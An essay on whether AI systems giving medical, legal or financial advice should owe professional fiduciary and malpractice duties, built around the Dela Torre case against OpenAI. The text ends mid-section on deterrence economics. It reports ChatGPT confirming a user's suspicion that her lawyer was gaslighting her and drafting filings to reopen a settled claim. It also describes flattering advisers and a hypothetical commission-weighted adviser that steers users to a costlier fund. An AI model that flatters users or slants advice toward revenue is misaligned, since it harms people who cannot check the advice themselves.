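# Should AI Systems That Give Expert Advice Be Held to Professional Fiduciary Standards?

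## What fiduciary duty, licensing and malpractice law do for a client

Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers have legal obligations that most sellers do not. Fiduciary duty requires them to put the client's interests ahead of their own. Licensing laws let them practice only with the state's permission, and malpractice law makes them pay for harm that their incompetence causes. An AI adviser, meaning an AI system that fits medical, legal or financial advice to a person's own situation, now does part of the same work, mostly without these obligations. Legal scholars, regulators and AI companies disagree about whether the obligations should extend to AI advice and who would owe them. Most of the law discussed here is American, and much of it varies by state.

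The case of Graciela Dela Torre shows the difference. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) takes the story from a complaint that her insurer, Nippon Life, later filed against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. Her lawyer told her that she had signed a release and that the court had dismissed the case with prejudice, meaning for good. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and got the answer that he was. She fired her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself, with filings she drafted with ChatGPT's help.

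If her lawyer's answer had been wrong, she could have sued him for malpractice and complained to the state's disciplinary authority, which can suspend or disbar a lawyer. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) leave a user who asks ChatGPT the same question with much less recourse. They offer the service "as is", require the user not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and cap OpenAI's total liability at $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater.

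### Advice that the client cannot check

Haupt (2019), in *Artificial Professional Advice*, traces the value of professional advice to the professional's knowledge, which the client lacks and needs in order to decide. The same gap in knowledge leaves the client unable to tell good advice from bad. Dela Torre had two confident answers and no legal training to help her choose between them. The client can't reliably judge advice by its results either, because patients sometimes recover after poor treatment and careful lawyers sometimes lose.

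The adviser may also profit from advising badly. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns more by filing a hopeless motion than by writing a short letter explaining why it is hopeless, and a broker may earn a higher commission on the worse of two funds. In most markets customers punish this by going elsewhere, but a client who cannot recognize bad advice has no reason to leave. The law has somewhat different remedies for incompetence and self-interest.

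### Fiduciary duty

A fiduciary is entrusted with another person's interests and must put them first and act competently. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, collects the classic formulations of this duty on his company's site, TeachPrivacy. In 1928 Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, wrote that a trustee must meet a standard "stricter than the morals of the market place". A New York court held in 1972 that neither party to a fiduciary relationship may take selfish advantage of the other's trust.

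The exact duties vary with the relationship. Under the duty of loyalty, advisers may not serve themselves or a third party at the client's expense. A lawyer who urged Dela Torre to reopen her case to earn fees would breach this duty even if the motions were flawless. Under the duty of care, the lawyer must bring the competence and attention that the role requires, which here means at least reading the release. Candor requires the lawyer to disclose conflicts of interest and to tell the client unwelcome facts, such as that her claim is over. Confidentiality protects what she tells the lawyer. Good faith is the vaguest of these duties, and is mainly breached by advisers who follow the letter of their obligations while working against the client.

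In many states, a client who proves that an adviser was disloyal can recover the adviser's fee or profit without showing any loss. Outsiders can also be liable. One of Solove's examples is *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965), in which a federal court in Ohio held that an insurer may have to pay for inducing a doctor to break a patient's confidence.

### Licensure and unauthorized practice

Licensure is state permission to practice a profession. Applicants must usually hold a degree and pass an examination and a character check. Each license covers a defined scope of practice, so a nurse, a pharmacist and a surgeon may do different things for the same patient. A board or court can discipline license holders and, for serious misconduct, revoke their licenses. Haupt defends a properly calibrated license as a signal of reliability that clients have before they receive any advice.

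Doing licensed work without a license is unauthorized practice, an offense in most states. People may represent themselves in court, so Dela Torre could lawfully write her own motions. A friend without a license could not lawfully have given her the advice that ChatGPT gave, and Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, considers that hypothetical case clear-cut. The restriction has not always been so widespread. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practice law in 1842, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter. The Illinois supreme court, however, refused in 1841 to accept a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, reasoning that litigants needed protection from the ignorance of "pretenders", and in 1917 the state barred corporations from selling legal services.

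It is hard to define what counts as practicing law. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes two disputes that show roughly where the boundary lies. In 1967 a court convicted a man who was not a lawyer for publishing a bestseller on estate planning, but the conviction was overturned on free-speech grounds. In 2014 South Carolina's supreme court cleared LegalZoom, a website that fills in legal forms from customers' entries, because filling in a form was not legal advice. General information and clerical help are therefore fairly safe. It is much harder to argue that a chatbot is not practicing law when it assesses one person's release and then drafts the motion against it.

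### Malpractice

Malpractice liability requires a professional to pay for harm caused by falling below the standard of care, the level of competence against which a court judges the professional's conduct. According to *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a patient must prove that the physician had a duty to treat the patient and breached it by departing from professional standards, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury led to damages a court can redress. Courtemanche and Garuccio also report that 31% of US physicians have been sued for malpractice at some point in their careers, and that more than 70% of the suits ended without a payment.

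The duty can arise more easily than many people assume. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a lawyer told a woman at a first meeting that he did not think she had a case, and she let the deadline for suing pass. His firm never billed her, but Minnesota's supreme court upheld a verdict of about $650,000 against it. Under the court's test, a lawyer-client relationship forms when someone seeks and receives legal advice from an attorney in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. Pierga applies this test to ChatGPT and concludes that a human in its place would probably have engaged in unauthorized practice of law.

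Licensing tests and limits on scope of practice apply before the client receives any advice. A malpractice suit comes after an injury, and only if the client notices the injury, can trace it to the advice and has lost enough to make a suit worthwhile. Fiduciary duty governs the adviser's conduct while giving the advice, though a court enforces it later. A licensing board also disciplines advisers after the conduct, but it can act on misconduct that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

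### How the professions differ

Patients rely mainly on malpractice law to hold doctors accountable. Courts readily describe the doctor-patient relationship as fiduciary, but they disagree on whether this gives patients any additional protection. The California Supreme Court held in *Moore v. Regents* (1990) that a doctor must disclose research and financial interests that may affect medical judgment. In *Neade v. Portes* (2000), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to allow a separate fiduciary claim over a doctor's undisclosed incentive to limit care because it duplicated the malpractice claim.

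Lawyers are subject to fairly strict fiduciary duties, licensing and malpractice law, including detailed rules on conflicts of interest. But their clients have more difficulty proving causation. A client who lost a lawsuit through her lawyer's mistake must usually prove that she would otherwise have won, which means trying the original case inside the malpractice case. If Dela Torre's release was as solid as her lawyer believed, bad advice could not have lost her the claim, but it could still have left her paying fees and penalties for a pointless fight.

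In finance, the duty depends on the adviser's legal category. A registered investment adviser is a fiduciary throughout the relationship under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). A broker, who carries out trades and often earns a commission on them, has been subject since June 2020 to a federal rule called Regulation Best Interest. A broker recommending an investment to a retail customer may not put their own interest ahead of the customer's, but ordinarily has no duty to monitor the account afterward. Even an investment adviser's clients have a weaker right to sue than the word "fiduciary" suggests. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Court held that the Act lets them void the contract and recover their fees, but not claim damages. Enforcement therefore falls largely to the Securities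 and Exchange Commission, although clients can still bring claims under state law.

### Negligence, professional liability and product liability

A person harmed by an AI adviser could sue for ordinary negligence or product liability instead of malpractice. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken. In a malpractice case, the jury compares the defendant with a competent member of the profession, so both sides normally need expert witnesses. Product liability applies to the makers and sellers of products with defects in their manufacture, design or warnings. Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, so the injured person need not prove that anyone was careless. For defects in design or warnings, courts in many states apply a test closer to negligence, such as whether a reasonable alternative design would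 have prevented the harm.

The choice changes what a court would examine. In a negligence claim over Dela Torre's chat, the court would examine whether OpenAI took reasonable care in building and releasing ChatGPT. In a professional claim, it would compare the chatbot's answer with a competent lawyer's. In a product claim, it would compare ChatGPT with a version designed to decline such questions. The attorney Eran Kahana argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that this last comparison is the right one because the failure was one of design. But a product claim faces an obstacle in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), where a federal appeals court declined to treat the ideas in an encyclopedia of mushrooms as a product. Two people had relied on the book and eaten poisonous mushrooms. The older cases do not settle whether a chatbot's answer resembles the text of a book or the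 working of a machine.

### Who would carry the duty

Any of these claims needs a defendant, and the candidates are the model, its developer, its deployer, and a human professional who uses it.

The model is the least plausible party to hold to these standards. It has no legal personality and no assets, so it can't hold a license or pay damages. Haupt quotes the law professor Jack Balkin, who wants laws for "robot operators" instead of laws of robotics.

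The developer is the company that trains and maintains the model. It has the most control over how the system responds, including whether it declines a question or flatters the user. The deployer is the organization that offers the AI adviser to users. A hospital that runs a symptom checker on another company's model is only a deployer. It knows its patients and chooses the setting, but it cannot retrain the model. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so that case is simpler than the hospital's.

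The law is clearest for the human professional. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), as Pierga summarizes it, the American Bar Association told lawyers that they must understand the benefits and risks of the AI systems they use, protect clients' confidences and review the output before relying on it. The lawyer's duties to the client do not change. Haupt cautions that supervision helps only if the supervisor is qualified to supervise, and a good physician who does not understand the technology may not be. She finds that the existing framework can largely accommodate such tools, and sees the greatest challenge to it in machine learning that advises patients directly, with no professional in between. Dela Torre's exchange with ChatGPT was the legal equivalent.

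### What the companies' terms provide

Companies that offer chatbots to the public use their contracts to decline the role of a professional. Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use disclaimers about legal advice to shift liability toward users. OpenAI's terms require users to check the output for accuracy. Users must also take disputes to individual arbitration or small claims court unless they opt out of arbitration within 30 days. The terms cap damages only as far as the law permits, so a court could refuse to enforce the cap.

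Professionals can rarely use a contract to avoid liability for negligence. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.8(h) bars lawyers from limiting their malpractice liability in advance unless the client has a separate lawyer for that agreement. California's supreme court struck down a hospital's release from liability for negligence in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963).

The disclaimers may still work. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that a malpractice claim needs some kind of contract to give advice, and that OpenAI's wording makes such a contract harder to show. He may overstate the requirement, since reasonable reliance was enough in *Togstad*. But that test concerns advice from an attorney, and a user who has accepted a notice against relying on the output will find it harder to show that the reliance was reasonable.

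ChatGPT drafts contracts on request. According to TeachPrivacy, OpenAI and Anthropic have both launched features that analyze a person's medical records and give personalized advice. Kalish notes that OpenAI defends ChatGPT in its court filings as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice".

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, barred users from using the company's services for the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The rule restricted what customers did with the system, not how it answered. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI work, wrote within days that the model's behavior had not changed. Many people mistakenly believe that OpenAI stopped the system from giving such advice. CLEAR's *OpenAI restricted from providing advice that requires professional licensing*, a notice from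 an association of licensing regulators, described tailored guidance as outside what the system may offer. A law firm's client note, KJK's *ChatGPT Restrictions Explained* (2025), was still announcing a ban in December.

The restriction was not new. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found the line about licensed advice in earlier versions, and an older copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* already barred customers from offering tailored legal advice without review by a qualified person. National Law Review's account of the Nippon complaint dates the supposed prohibition to October 2024, but OpenAI's public changelog has no entry for that month.

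The correction does not resolve the complaint Muldowney and Bender (2025) made at the time in *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*. They accept that the chatbot's behavior stayed the same, but object that OpenAI keeps earning money from people who seek such advice while leaving them to bear the consequences.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, are clearer about who must follow the rule. They prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, and they forbid customers to state or imply that the AI holds credentials. In effect, OpenAI asks deployers who build on its models to involve a professional, though ChatGPT's own users do without one. A deployer who ignores the rule may lose access to OpenAI's systems, but the policy offers no compensation to clients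 who receive bad advice from the deployer's tool.

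## The legal and philosophical case for a fiduciary duty, and the case against

OpenAI's terms show what the company is willing to promise, but a fiduciary duty can arise without a promise to accept one. Trustees and lawyers owe the duty because of their role. In other relationships, a court decides based on how the two sides have dealt with each other. Robo-advisers, the automated services that recommend or manage investments, fall into the first group because they register as investment advisers. Most AI advisers have no such role, so the case for a duty has to rest on their dealings with users.

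Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes that case in detail. It comes down to five premises:

1. *Discretion.* The company that controls an AI adviser makes continuing choices that affect important interests of the user.
2. *Vulnerability.* The user cannot adequately guard against bad choices.
3. *Undertaking.* The company has undertaken, in words or by its conduct, to act in the user's interest.
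4. *Reliance.* The user reasonably relies on that undertaking.
5. *Duty.* Anyone who stands in this position toward another person owes that person a fiduciary duty.

It follows that the company owes the user a fiduciary duty. Lange derives duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candor from that duty, but offers them as standards for how companies organize their work, not as grounds for individual users to sue. A court would have to accept the premises as a matter of law, and all of them are disputable.

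### Control and vulnerability

Developers choose an assistant's training, persona and memory, and when it declines or intervenes. They keep revising these after people have come to depend on the product. Many human fiduciaries only advise. A lawyer who recommends a settlement leaves the decision to the client, and an investment adviser who never touches the client's account is still a fiduciary. Influence over the decision is enough, because the client cannot assess the advice. The same reasoning answers the objection that an AI assistant only advises, and that Dela Torre decided for herself to fire her lawyers while nobody at OpenAI exercised any discretion over her claim.

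When the developer and the deployer are different companies, Lange assigns each duty to whoever controls the relevant work. A company that sets the training goals owes loyalty in setting them, while one that controls monitoring and revisions owes care and good faith in doing so. Companies that share control share the duties. For the hospital whose symptom checker runs on another company's model, the developer would be responsible for training the model to flatter, and the hospital for failing to notice that patients were getting bad advice. Lange leaves open who, if anyone, owes a duty when users download a model and run it themselves.

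Users' vulnerability is easier to show, but it is weaker support for a fiduciary duty. Users have no access to the training data or the company's evaluations, and leaving the service does not undo advice they have already followed. But airline passengers cannot inspect the engines, and people don't consider the airline their fiduciary. Employees, in Lange's example, depend on the discretion of an employer who is not their fiduciary. The case for a fiduciary duty therefore depends mostly on the undertaking.

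### Whether a disclaimer defeats the undertaking

Lange argues that a company makes the undertaking through the design of its product. A company that builds an assistant for advice gives it an attentive manner and, in every conversation, invites people to depend on it. According to Lange, fiduciary law typically treats such undertakings as binding even where the contract disclaims them.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the duty on humanlike design, arguing that a company that designs a conversational agent to come across as an understanding and competent adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities. Erickson answers the objection that a chatbot is only a tool, like a hammer or a stove, by arguing that ordinary tools do not simulate an adviser or guide their owners through every area of life. But manner alone seems a poor test. The task the company built the system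 to do is better evidence of what the company has undertaken. A curt system that reads a patient's scan and recommends surgery involves a far greater undertaking than a warm chatbot that sells shoes.

Companies sometimes make claims in their marketing that they deny in their disclaimers. Haupt gives the example of Dr. A.I., a symptom service that the company HealthTap connected to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in 2017. HealthTap's press release called it an "Always-On Physician", but the disclaimer on Amazon's site described it as an informational tool and "not a doctor". Haupt expects that people would consult it about medical problems anyway. Speech may also increase their reliance, because a website can list several possible conditions, while a listener may take Alexa's first answer as the correct one.

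A disclaimer can weaken a claim of reasonable reliance, and it can also be evidence that the company never undertook to act for the user. Both effects depend on whether the product behaves as the disclaimer says. If a service explains how releases generally work and stops when the user asks about her own, the disclaimer is accurate. If it interprets her release and drafts her motion, a court that looks at conduct has good reason to discount the wording. Disclaimers have also become rarer in the conversations themselves. *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon, Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) reports that the share of AI responses with a medical disclaimer fell from an average of 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. A warning that appears only in the terms of use is weak evidence of what the user understood.

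A disclaimer of fiduciary duty still has some legal force. Courts often hold businesses to written agreements that neither is the other's fiduciary. Lange describes a tendency in fiduciary law, which a court might decline to extend to software. Legislatures could settle the matter by voiding such disclaimers, as some bills would.

### Whether one question creates reliance

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many days they have to appeal a judgment, gets a wrong answer and misses the deadline. They relied on the answer, but they used the chatbot much as they would a reference book: they asked for a fact that the court's website could have supplied, and they gave no information about their own case.

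Lange judges the strength of an undertaking by the system's purpose, how much personal disclosure it invites, and how long and continuously people are meant to use it. Above a certain threshold all the duties apply, and a stronger undertaking makes each more demanding. A tool meant for a single session may fall below the threshold, while a general-purpose assistant meets it once someone has used it for months, with custom instructions and stored personal details.

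The emphasis on duration suits companion chatbots better than professional advice. In *Togstad*, a single meeting was enough to create an attorney-client relationship, and a user who uploads a settlement and asks whether she can reopen it may also need only one session. A better test for AI advisers is whether the system applied expert knowledge to facts about a particular person. The US Supreme Court drew a comparable distinction in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), when it held that the publishers of impersonal investment newsletters were not investment advisers under the federal statute. Advice about Dela Torre's release is personal in this sense, unlike a general answer about appeal deadlines, which resembles the newsletters.

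The reliance must also be reasonable, which depends partly on how well the system performs. It is hard to call trust unreasonable when the system outperforms many professionals, and a company that advertises such results cannot easily argue that users should not have believed them. Reliance is harder to justify for a user who has already caught the same system inventing court cases.

### From personal data to professional advice

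The idea of treating technology companies as fiduciaries comes from privacy law. On TeachPrivacy, Solove traces it to the Canadian scholar Ian Kerr, who observed in 2001 that some relationships between online services and their users had every element of a fiduciary relationship. Solove made a similar argument in 2004. The best-known version is Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015). *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes Balkin's definition of an information fiduciary as a person or business that has taken on special duties regarding the information it obtains through its relationship with someone.

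Balkin wanted to reconcile privacy rules with the First Amendment, which protects speech. The law can punish a doctor for revealing a patient's secrets. Balkin argues that if online companies are in a similar position of trust, the state may regulate them somewhat more strictly than others who hold the same information. The parallel with advice is even closer. Haupt points out that the First Amendment is no defense to a malpractice suit over bad advice, even though the advice is speech. But the Supreme Court said in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that it had never recognized "professional speech" as a separate category, so it is unclear how far this exception would extend.

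Balkin proposed a narrower duty than a professional's. He argued that people trusted Facebook with sensitive information, not that it was their doctor or lawyer. But a company could keep a patient's data confidential and still recommend the wrong drug. Haupt addressed this gap in 2019 by arguing that if a service would carry fiduciary duties in an office, all of them should apply when a company offers it through an app. A company offering a therapy app would then owe its users all of a therapist's fiduciary duties, as well as protection of their data.

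In 2020 Anthony Aguirre and colleagues applied the duty of loyalty to assistants such as Alexa and Siri. These appear to act for their users, but companies may design them with conflicts of interest. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) derive several duties from that work. An assistant should have no conflicts of interest, have transparent objectives, flag potential conflicts, and ask the user for enough input.

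Benthall and Shekman take no position on which companies should be fiduciaries. They describe how a company that already is one could design a system to comply, in six steps:

1. Establish the context in which the system will work, and its rules.
2. Identify the principals, meaning the people to whom the company owes loyalty.
3. Assess the principals' interests.
4. Combine those interests if there is more than one principal.
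5. Check that the system is loyal to them.
6. Check that it meets the level of care that the context requires.

The order matters because nobody can test a system for loyalty before deciding whom it should serve. In a medical system, the principals would be the patients, not the staff who operate it, although the staff may give it most of its instructions. Benthall and Shekman also caution against simply inferring people's interests from their behavior, since people may want a fiduciary because they have trouble acting in their own interest. They think the procedure may be necessary but cannot guarantee that a court will be satisfied.

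### Khan and Pozen's objections

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) argues that Balkin's proposal would not work for companies such as Facebook. Its best-known objection is that the directors of a public company already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. A second set of duties, owed to users, could therefore divide the directors' loyalties.

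Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the duties to shareholders and to users bind different parties. In Delaware, where the relevant companies are incorporated, corporate law imposes duties on directors, while Balkin's duty would fall on the corporation. Goldman Sachs and the asset manager BlackRock already often act as fiduciaries for their clients, while their directors owe loyalty to shareholders. Directors must also keep the company within the law, which would include any statutory duty to users. Courts rarely second-guess business decisions made in good faith. *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919) is the famous exception, but in that case Henry Ford had testified that his company existed to do good for everybody and only incidentally to make money.

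Tuch makes the stronger legal argument. Serwin, Richards and colleagues go further in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* (2026), arguing that Delaware law already obliges directors to oversee how their companies use personal data, because the business depends on that data. But directors owe that duty to the corporation, so a user who received bad advice would have no direct claim under it.

The companies would still have a financial reason to neglect their users. Khan and Pozen argue in *Symposium*, a summary of their article, that Facebook has little incentive to put users first as long as only advertisers pay it. Tuch answers that fiduciary law exists because of such temptations, but concedes that a strict duty might cut off some of the companies' income. A company that sells an AI adviser by subscription has less of a conflict, since its users pay it. But it still gains by keeping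 them engaged, and advertising or commissions would bring the conflict back.

Some of Khan and Pozen's arguments against a fiduciary duty for Facebook support one for AI advisers. They point out that Facebook provides a communications network rather than specialized, individual judgment, and does not need sensitive data to do so. An AI system that interprets someone's blood test does provide that kind of judgment, and it needs the test result. They also object that Facebook's users, unlike a fiduciary's clients, do not normally understand the terms of the relationship. More than two-thirds of users did not know that the company classified their interests and traits. Benthall and Shekman see this failure of consent as a reason to impose the duty, because it protects people when their own agreement cannot.

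The complaint that the duty is vague is harder to answer. An instruction to serve the user's best interests gives an engineer little idea of what to build. Richards and Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), would mainly prohibit companies from designing tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the interests of people who trust them. Benthall and Shekman combine a general rule against conflicts with specific rules for each field. Trust law developed this way. A court held in 1830 that trustees should put regular income ahead of speculation, and later reforms turned this into the prudent investor rule, which judges trustees by modern portfolio theory. The example is only partly reassuring, because AI companies might have to work for years under a duty with unsettled details.

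Khan and Pozen also fear that the proposal would encourage "an enervating complacency" about the platforms' power. Lawmakers who have declared Facebook a fiduciary may see less need to break it up or restrict its business model. Tuch thinks a strict duty could force some of the changes Khan and Pozen want. Lange shares part of their worry and warns that developers might adopt a few internal measures, claim to comply, and leave the conflict of interest in place. The danger is greatest if the duty is weak, since a company could then advertise itself as a fiduciary without giving anything up.

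### Default terms and loyal software

The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are simply a kind of contract term. A client and a lawyer cannot foresee every decision the lawyer will face, so they cannot write a complete contract. The law fills the gaps with the terms they would have chosen if bargaining took no time or money. The client pays a higher fee because the lawyer gives up chances to profit at the client's expense. On this contractarian view, the parties can agree to different terms, and OpenAI's "as is" clause looks like such an agreement.

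The view does not automatically favor the company. People rarely read terms of use, so accepting them is poor evidence of what they would have agreed to after real bargaining. It is hard to know whether informed users would want the duty if they had to pay for it. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer might well prefer free advice without a fiduciary duty to paid advice with one, but might choose differently when seriously ill.

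Lange leaves this dispute open, assuming only that a company owes more than its written terms specify. The answer matters for policy because a contractarian would let a company sell a clearly labeled adviser that carries no fiduciary duty. On Lange's account, the label would not be enough if the product still invited people to rely on it.

Another objection is that software cannot be loyal, because it has no commitments to keep or temptations to resist. Erickson replies that the duty would bind the companies that design and deploy the system. Corporations have no feelings either, yet banks serve as trustees. Lange holds that the duty of loyalty governs the conditions under which the company makes its decisions, not the system's behavior.

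This answers the objection but leaves a practical problem. A company with no conflict of interest may still produce a system that flatters its users, because developers commonly train models on human ratings and raters tend to reward agreement. Lange treats reliance on satisfaction ratings as a failure of care at first. It becomes disloyal if the company knowingly leaves the problem alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. Only experiments can show how loyally a given model behaves.

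### An adviser that earns a commission

Imagine a budgeting app with an AI adviser that runs on another company's model. The app earns $400 when a user buys Fund A and nothing when she buys Fund B. The funds are otherwise equivalent, but Fund A will cost this user $300 more in fees over the time she plans to hold it. Suppose that the adviser recommends whichever fund has the higher score:

score = value to the user + λ × commission

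Here λ is the commission's weight in the recommendation. If we set Fund B's value to the user at zero, Fund B scores 0 and Fund A scores −300 + 400λ. The adviser recommends Fund B as long as λ is below 0.75. If λ is 1, it recommends Fund A, and the user is $300 worse off than with Fund B. Training the adviser to increase revenue per conversation can produce the same preference, even if no engineer writes λ into the system.

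A breach of the duty of loyalty does not depend on the $300 loss. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from. She has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because her own interest compromised the decision. By the same reasoning, the app would be in breach even if Fund A turned out to be the better investment.

To eliminate the conflict, the app would have to stop taking commissions from funds. It could charge users a fee instead. Taking the same commission from both funds would not be enough, because the app would still profit from recommending a fund to someone who should pay off her credit card first.

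To neutralize it, the app could keep the commission but would have to hold λ at zero. It would keep commission rates out of the adviser's instructions, training data and the documents it consults, and stop tuning the adviser for revenue. Lange would also separate the staff responsible for commercial targets from those who design the advice, keep records of design decisions and have outsiders review them. The reviewers could run the same customer profiles twice, with the commission attached first to Fund A and then to Fund B, and check that the recommendations stay the same.

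Lange thinks neutralizing a conflict is harder with AI than with a human adviser. A human adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas training an AI system on a commercial measure makes that measure part of how the system forms its advice. A company that can neither eliminate nor neutralize the conflict must stop the activity, so in this case the app would have to stop recommending funds.

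Disclosure leaves both the commission and λ unchanged. Erickson would accept it for some conflicts, and gives the example of a platform that must tell users who ask about small-business loans that it has taken money from payday lenders. For the budgeting app, a useful notice beside the recommendation would say that the app earns $400 on Fund A and nothing on Fund B, and that Fund B is cheaper. Even then, the user would know that the advice might be biased but not by how much, and she consulted the adviser because she could not compare the funds herself. Lange adds that users forget warnings about sycophancy or assume that the current answer is an exception. US law is more permissive than Lange, and often lets an investment adviser keep a conflict if the client gives informed consent after full disclosure.

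The company that runs the app owes the duty of loyalty here, because it takes the commission and controls the adviser's instructions. The model's developer would share the duty if it had tuned the model to increase the app's sales or made its own deal with Fund A.

### What counts as competent advice

A duty of loyalty does not protect a user whose adviser has no conflict of interest but gives wrong advice. The duty of care covers that case, but a court would need a standard of care to judge the advice against.

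One candidate is the standard of the reasonable professional. Haupt notes that courts in medical malpractice cases generally look to customary care, meaning what doctors ordinarily do. Using this standard would give someone who consults an AI system the same protection as someone who consults a doctor, and courts already know how to apply it. But it fits AI awkwardly in some respects. A chatbot can't examine the patient as a doctor can, and has only what the patient provides. Custom also protects doctors who use an accepted treatment that nobody can fully explain, but there is no such custom for a new AI system.

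The professional standard could also be too low. Haupt asks what should happen when AI becomes better at diagnosis than doctors. Courts have sometimes demanded more than an industry's custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that could have warned of a storm, although most tug companies did not yet supply radios.

A pharmacist's duty to counsel is more limited. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a pharmacy had a record of a customer's allergy to aspirin and related painkillers but still filled her prescription for one of them. The Illinois Supreme Court recognized a narrow duty to warn the customer or her doctor, which the pharmacy could have met with a phone call. In *Cottam v. CVS* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that chooses to provide information about a drug's side effects must do so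 completely and accurately. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), Indiana's supreme court required pharmacists to stop refilling prescriptions for dangerous drugs when a customer was using them unreasonably fast. In all three cases, the pharmacy already had the information it needed.

These duties transfer easily to AI advisers. If a user mentions an allergy and later asks which painkiller to take, the system has the information it needs to warn her, and doing so takes less effort than a phone call. A company that gives its adviser a long-term memory could also become responsible for noticing patterns, as in *Hooks*. The standard is weak because it does not require the adviser to seek new information. A pharmacist usually deals with patients whom a doctor has already examined, but a chatbot may be the only adviser the user consults. A chatbot with only a pharmacist's duties might not be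 negligent if it failed to ask an obvious question, though a lawyer could be.

Courts could instead compare the adviser with a reasonable AI system. Etkin and Joralemon wrote in April 2026 that no court had yet formulated such a standard. Expert witnesses might put the user's question to competing models from the same period, or to a safer version of the same model. The standard would then rise as the technology improved. But if all the models had the same fault, it would be excused unless the court accepted, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that an industry's common practice can be negligent.

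The choice of standard matters most for systems that are good on average. Suppose doctors give a dangerous answer to some question once in 50 times and an AI system once in 200. A patient harmed by the system's bad answer could win under the professional standard, which is applied to that answer, but might lose under a standard applied to the system's overall record.

Some proposals apply the duty to the company's conduct rather than to individual answers. Lange argues that the duty of care includes a duty to investigate. A company breaches it by not looking for a pattern of harm that it could detect across many conversations, even if the harm was unavoidable. The company may limit such monitoring to protect privacy, but it may not design its system to avoid finding out about harm. Benthall and Shekman imagine a "prudent user rule", under which a social media company would be negligent if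 it treated engagement as a sign of users' interests despite research on addiction. Under rules like these, a company would be liable for ignoring thousands of bad answers, but a court would still have no help in deciding whether a particular answer was bad enough to breach the duty.

Care can include answering questions about risky behavior. Doctors may not prescribe banned drugs, but they may counsel patients who take them. Etkin and Joralemon would expect AI systems to give accurate warnings about dangerous combinations too, and they argue that a blanket refusal drives people to less reliable sources. Erickson similarly thinks a fiduciary system could provide information about vaping, because its role is to advise users, not to be their moral authority.

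The pharmacist's duties would be a sensible minimum for any AI adviser, since they require only using information the user has already provided. Where a system takes over a professional's whole task, as ChatGPT did for Dela Torre, there is a good case for holding it to the professional's standard. A competent lawyer would have examined the release before telling her that her own lawyer was gaslighting her. Even a pharmacist's duty might have required a warning, because her lawyer's explanation was apparently in the correspondence she uploaded. To win under a reasonable AI system standard, she would have had to show what other chatbots would have told her at the time.

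## How the threat of a lawsuit is supposed to make advice safer

A standard of care changes an adviser's conduct only if there is a penalty for falling below it. The prospect of a malpractice payment is supposed to keep advisers careful, which lawyers and economists call deterrence. The economic theory owes much to Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Studdert, Brennan and Thomas, 2000) calls a landmark.

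### The model

Let x be what an adviser spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of harm at that level of spending, and D the cost of the harm to the client. Society wants to minimize the total:

x + p(x)·D

The adviser pays all of x but only part of D. If q is the share of the harm that comes back to the adviser as liability, a self-interested adviser minimizes

x + q·p(x)·D

When q is 1, the two sums are equal and the adviser takes as much care as society wants, but when q is lower, the adviser takes too little. Society gains from any precaution that prevents more than a dollar of expected harm per dollar spent, while an adviser whose q is 2% loses money on any precaution that prevents less than $50 of expected harm per dollar.

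In a hypothetical case, a deployer can spend $5 million to fix a fault in its AI adviser and prevent 100 injuries that would cost users $200,000 each. The fix would prevent $20 million of harm. At a q of 2%, however, it would save the deployer only $400,000 in liability, so the deployer leaves the fault in place. It pays for the fix only once q exceeds 25%.

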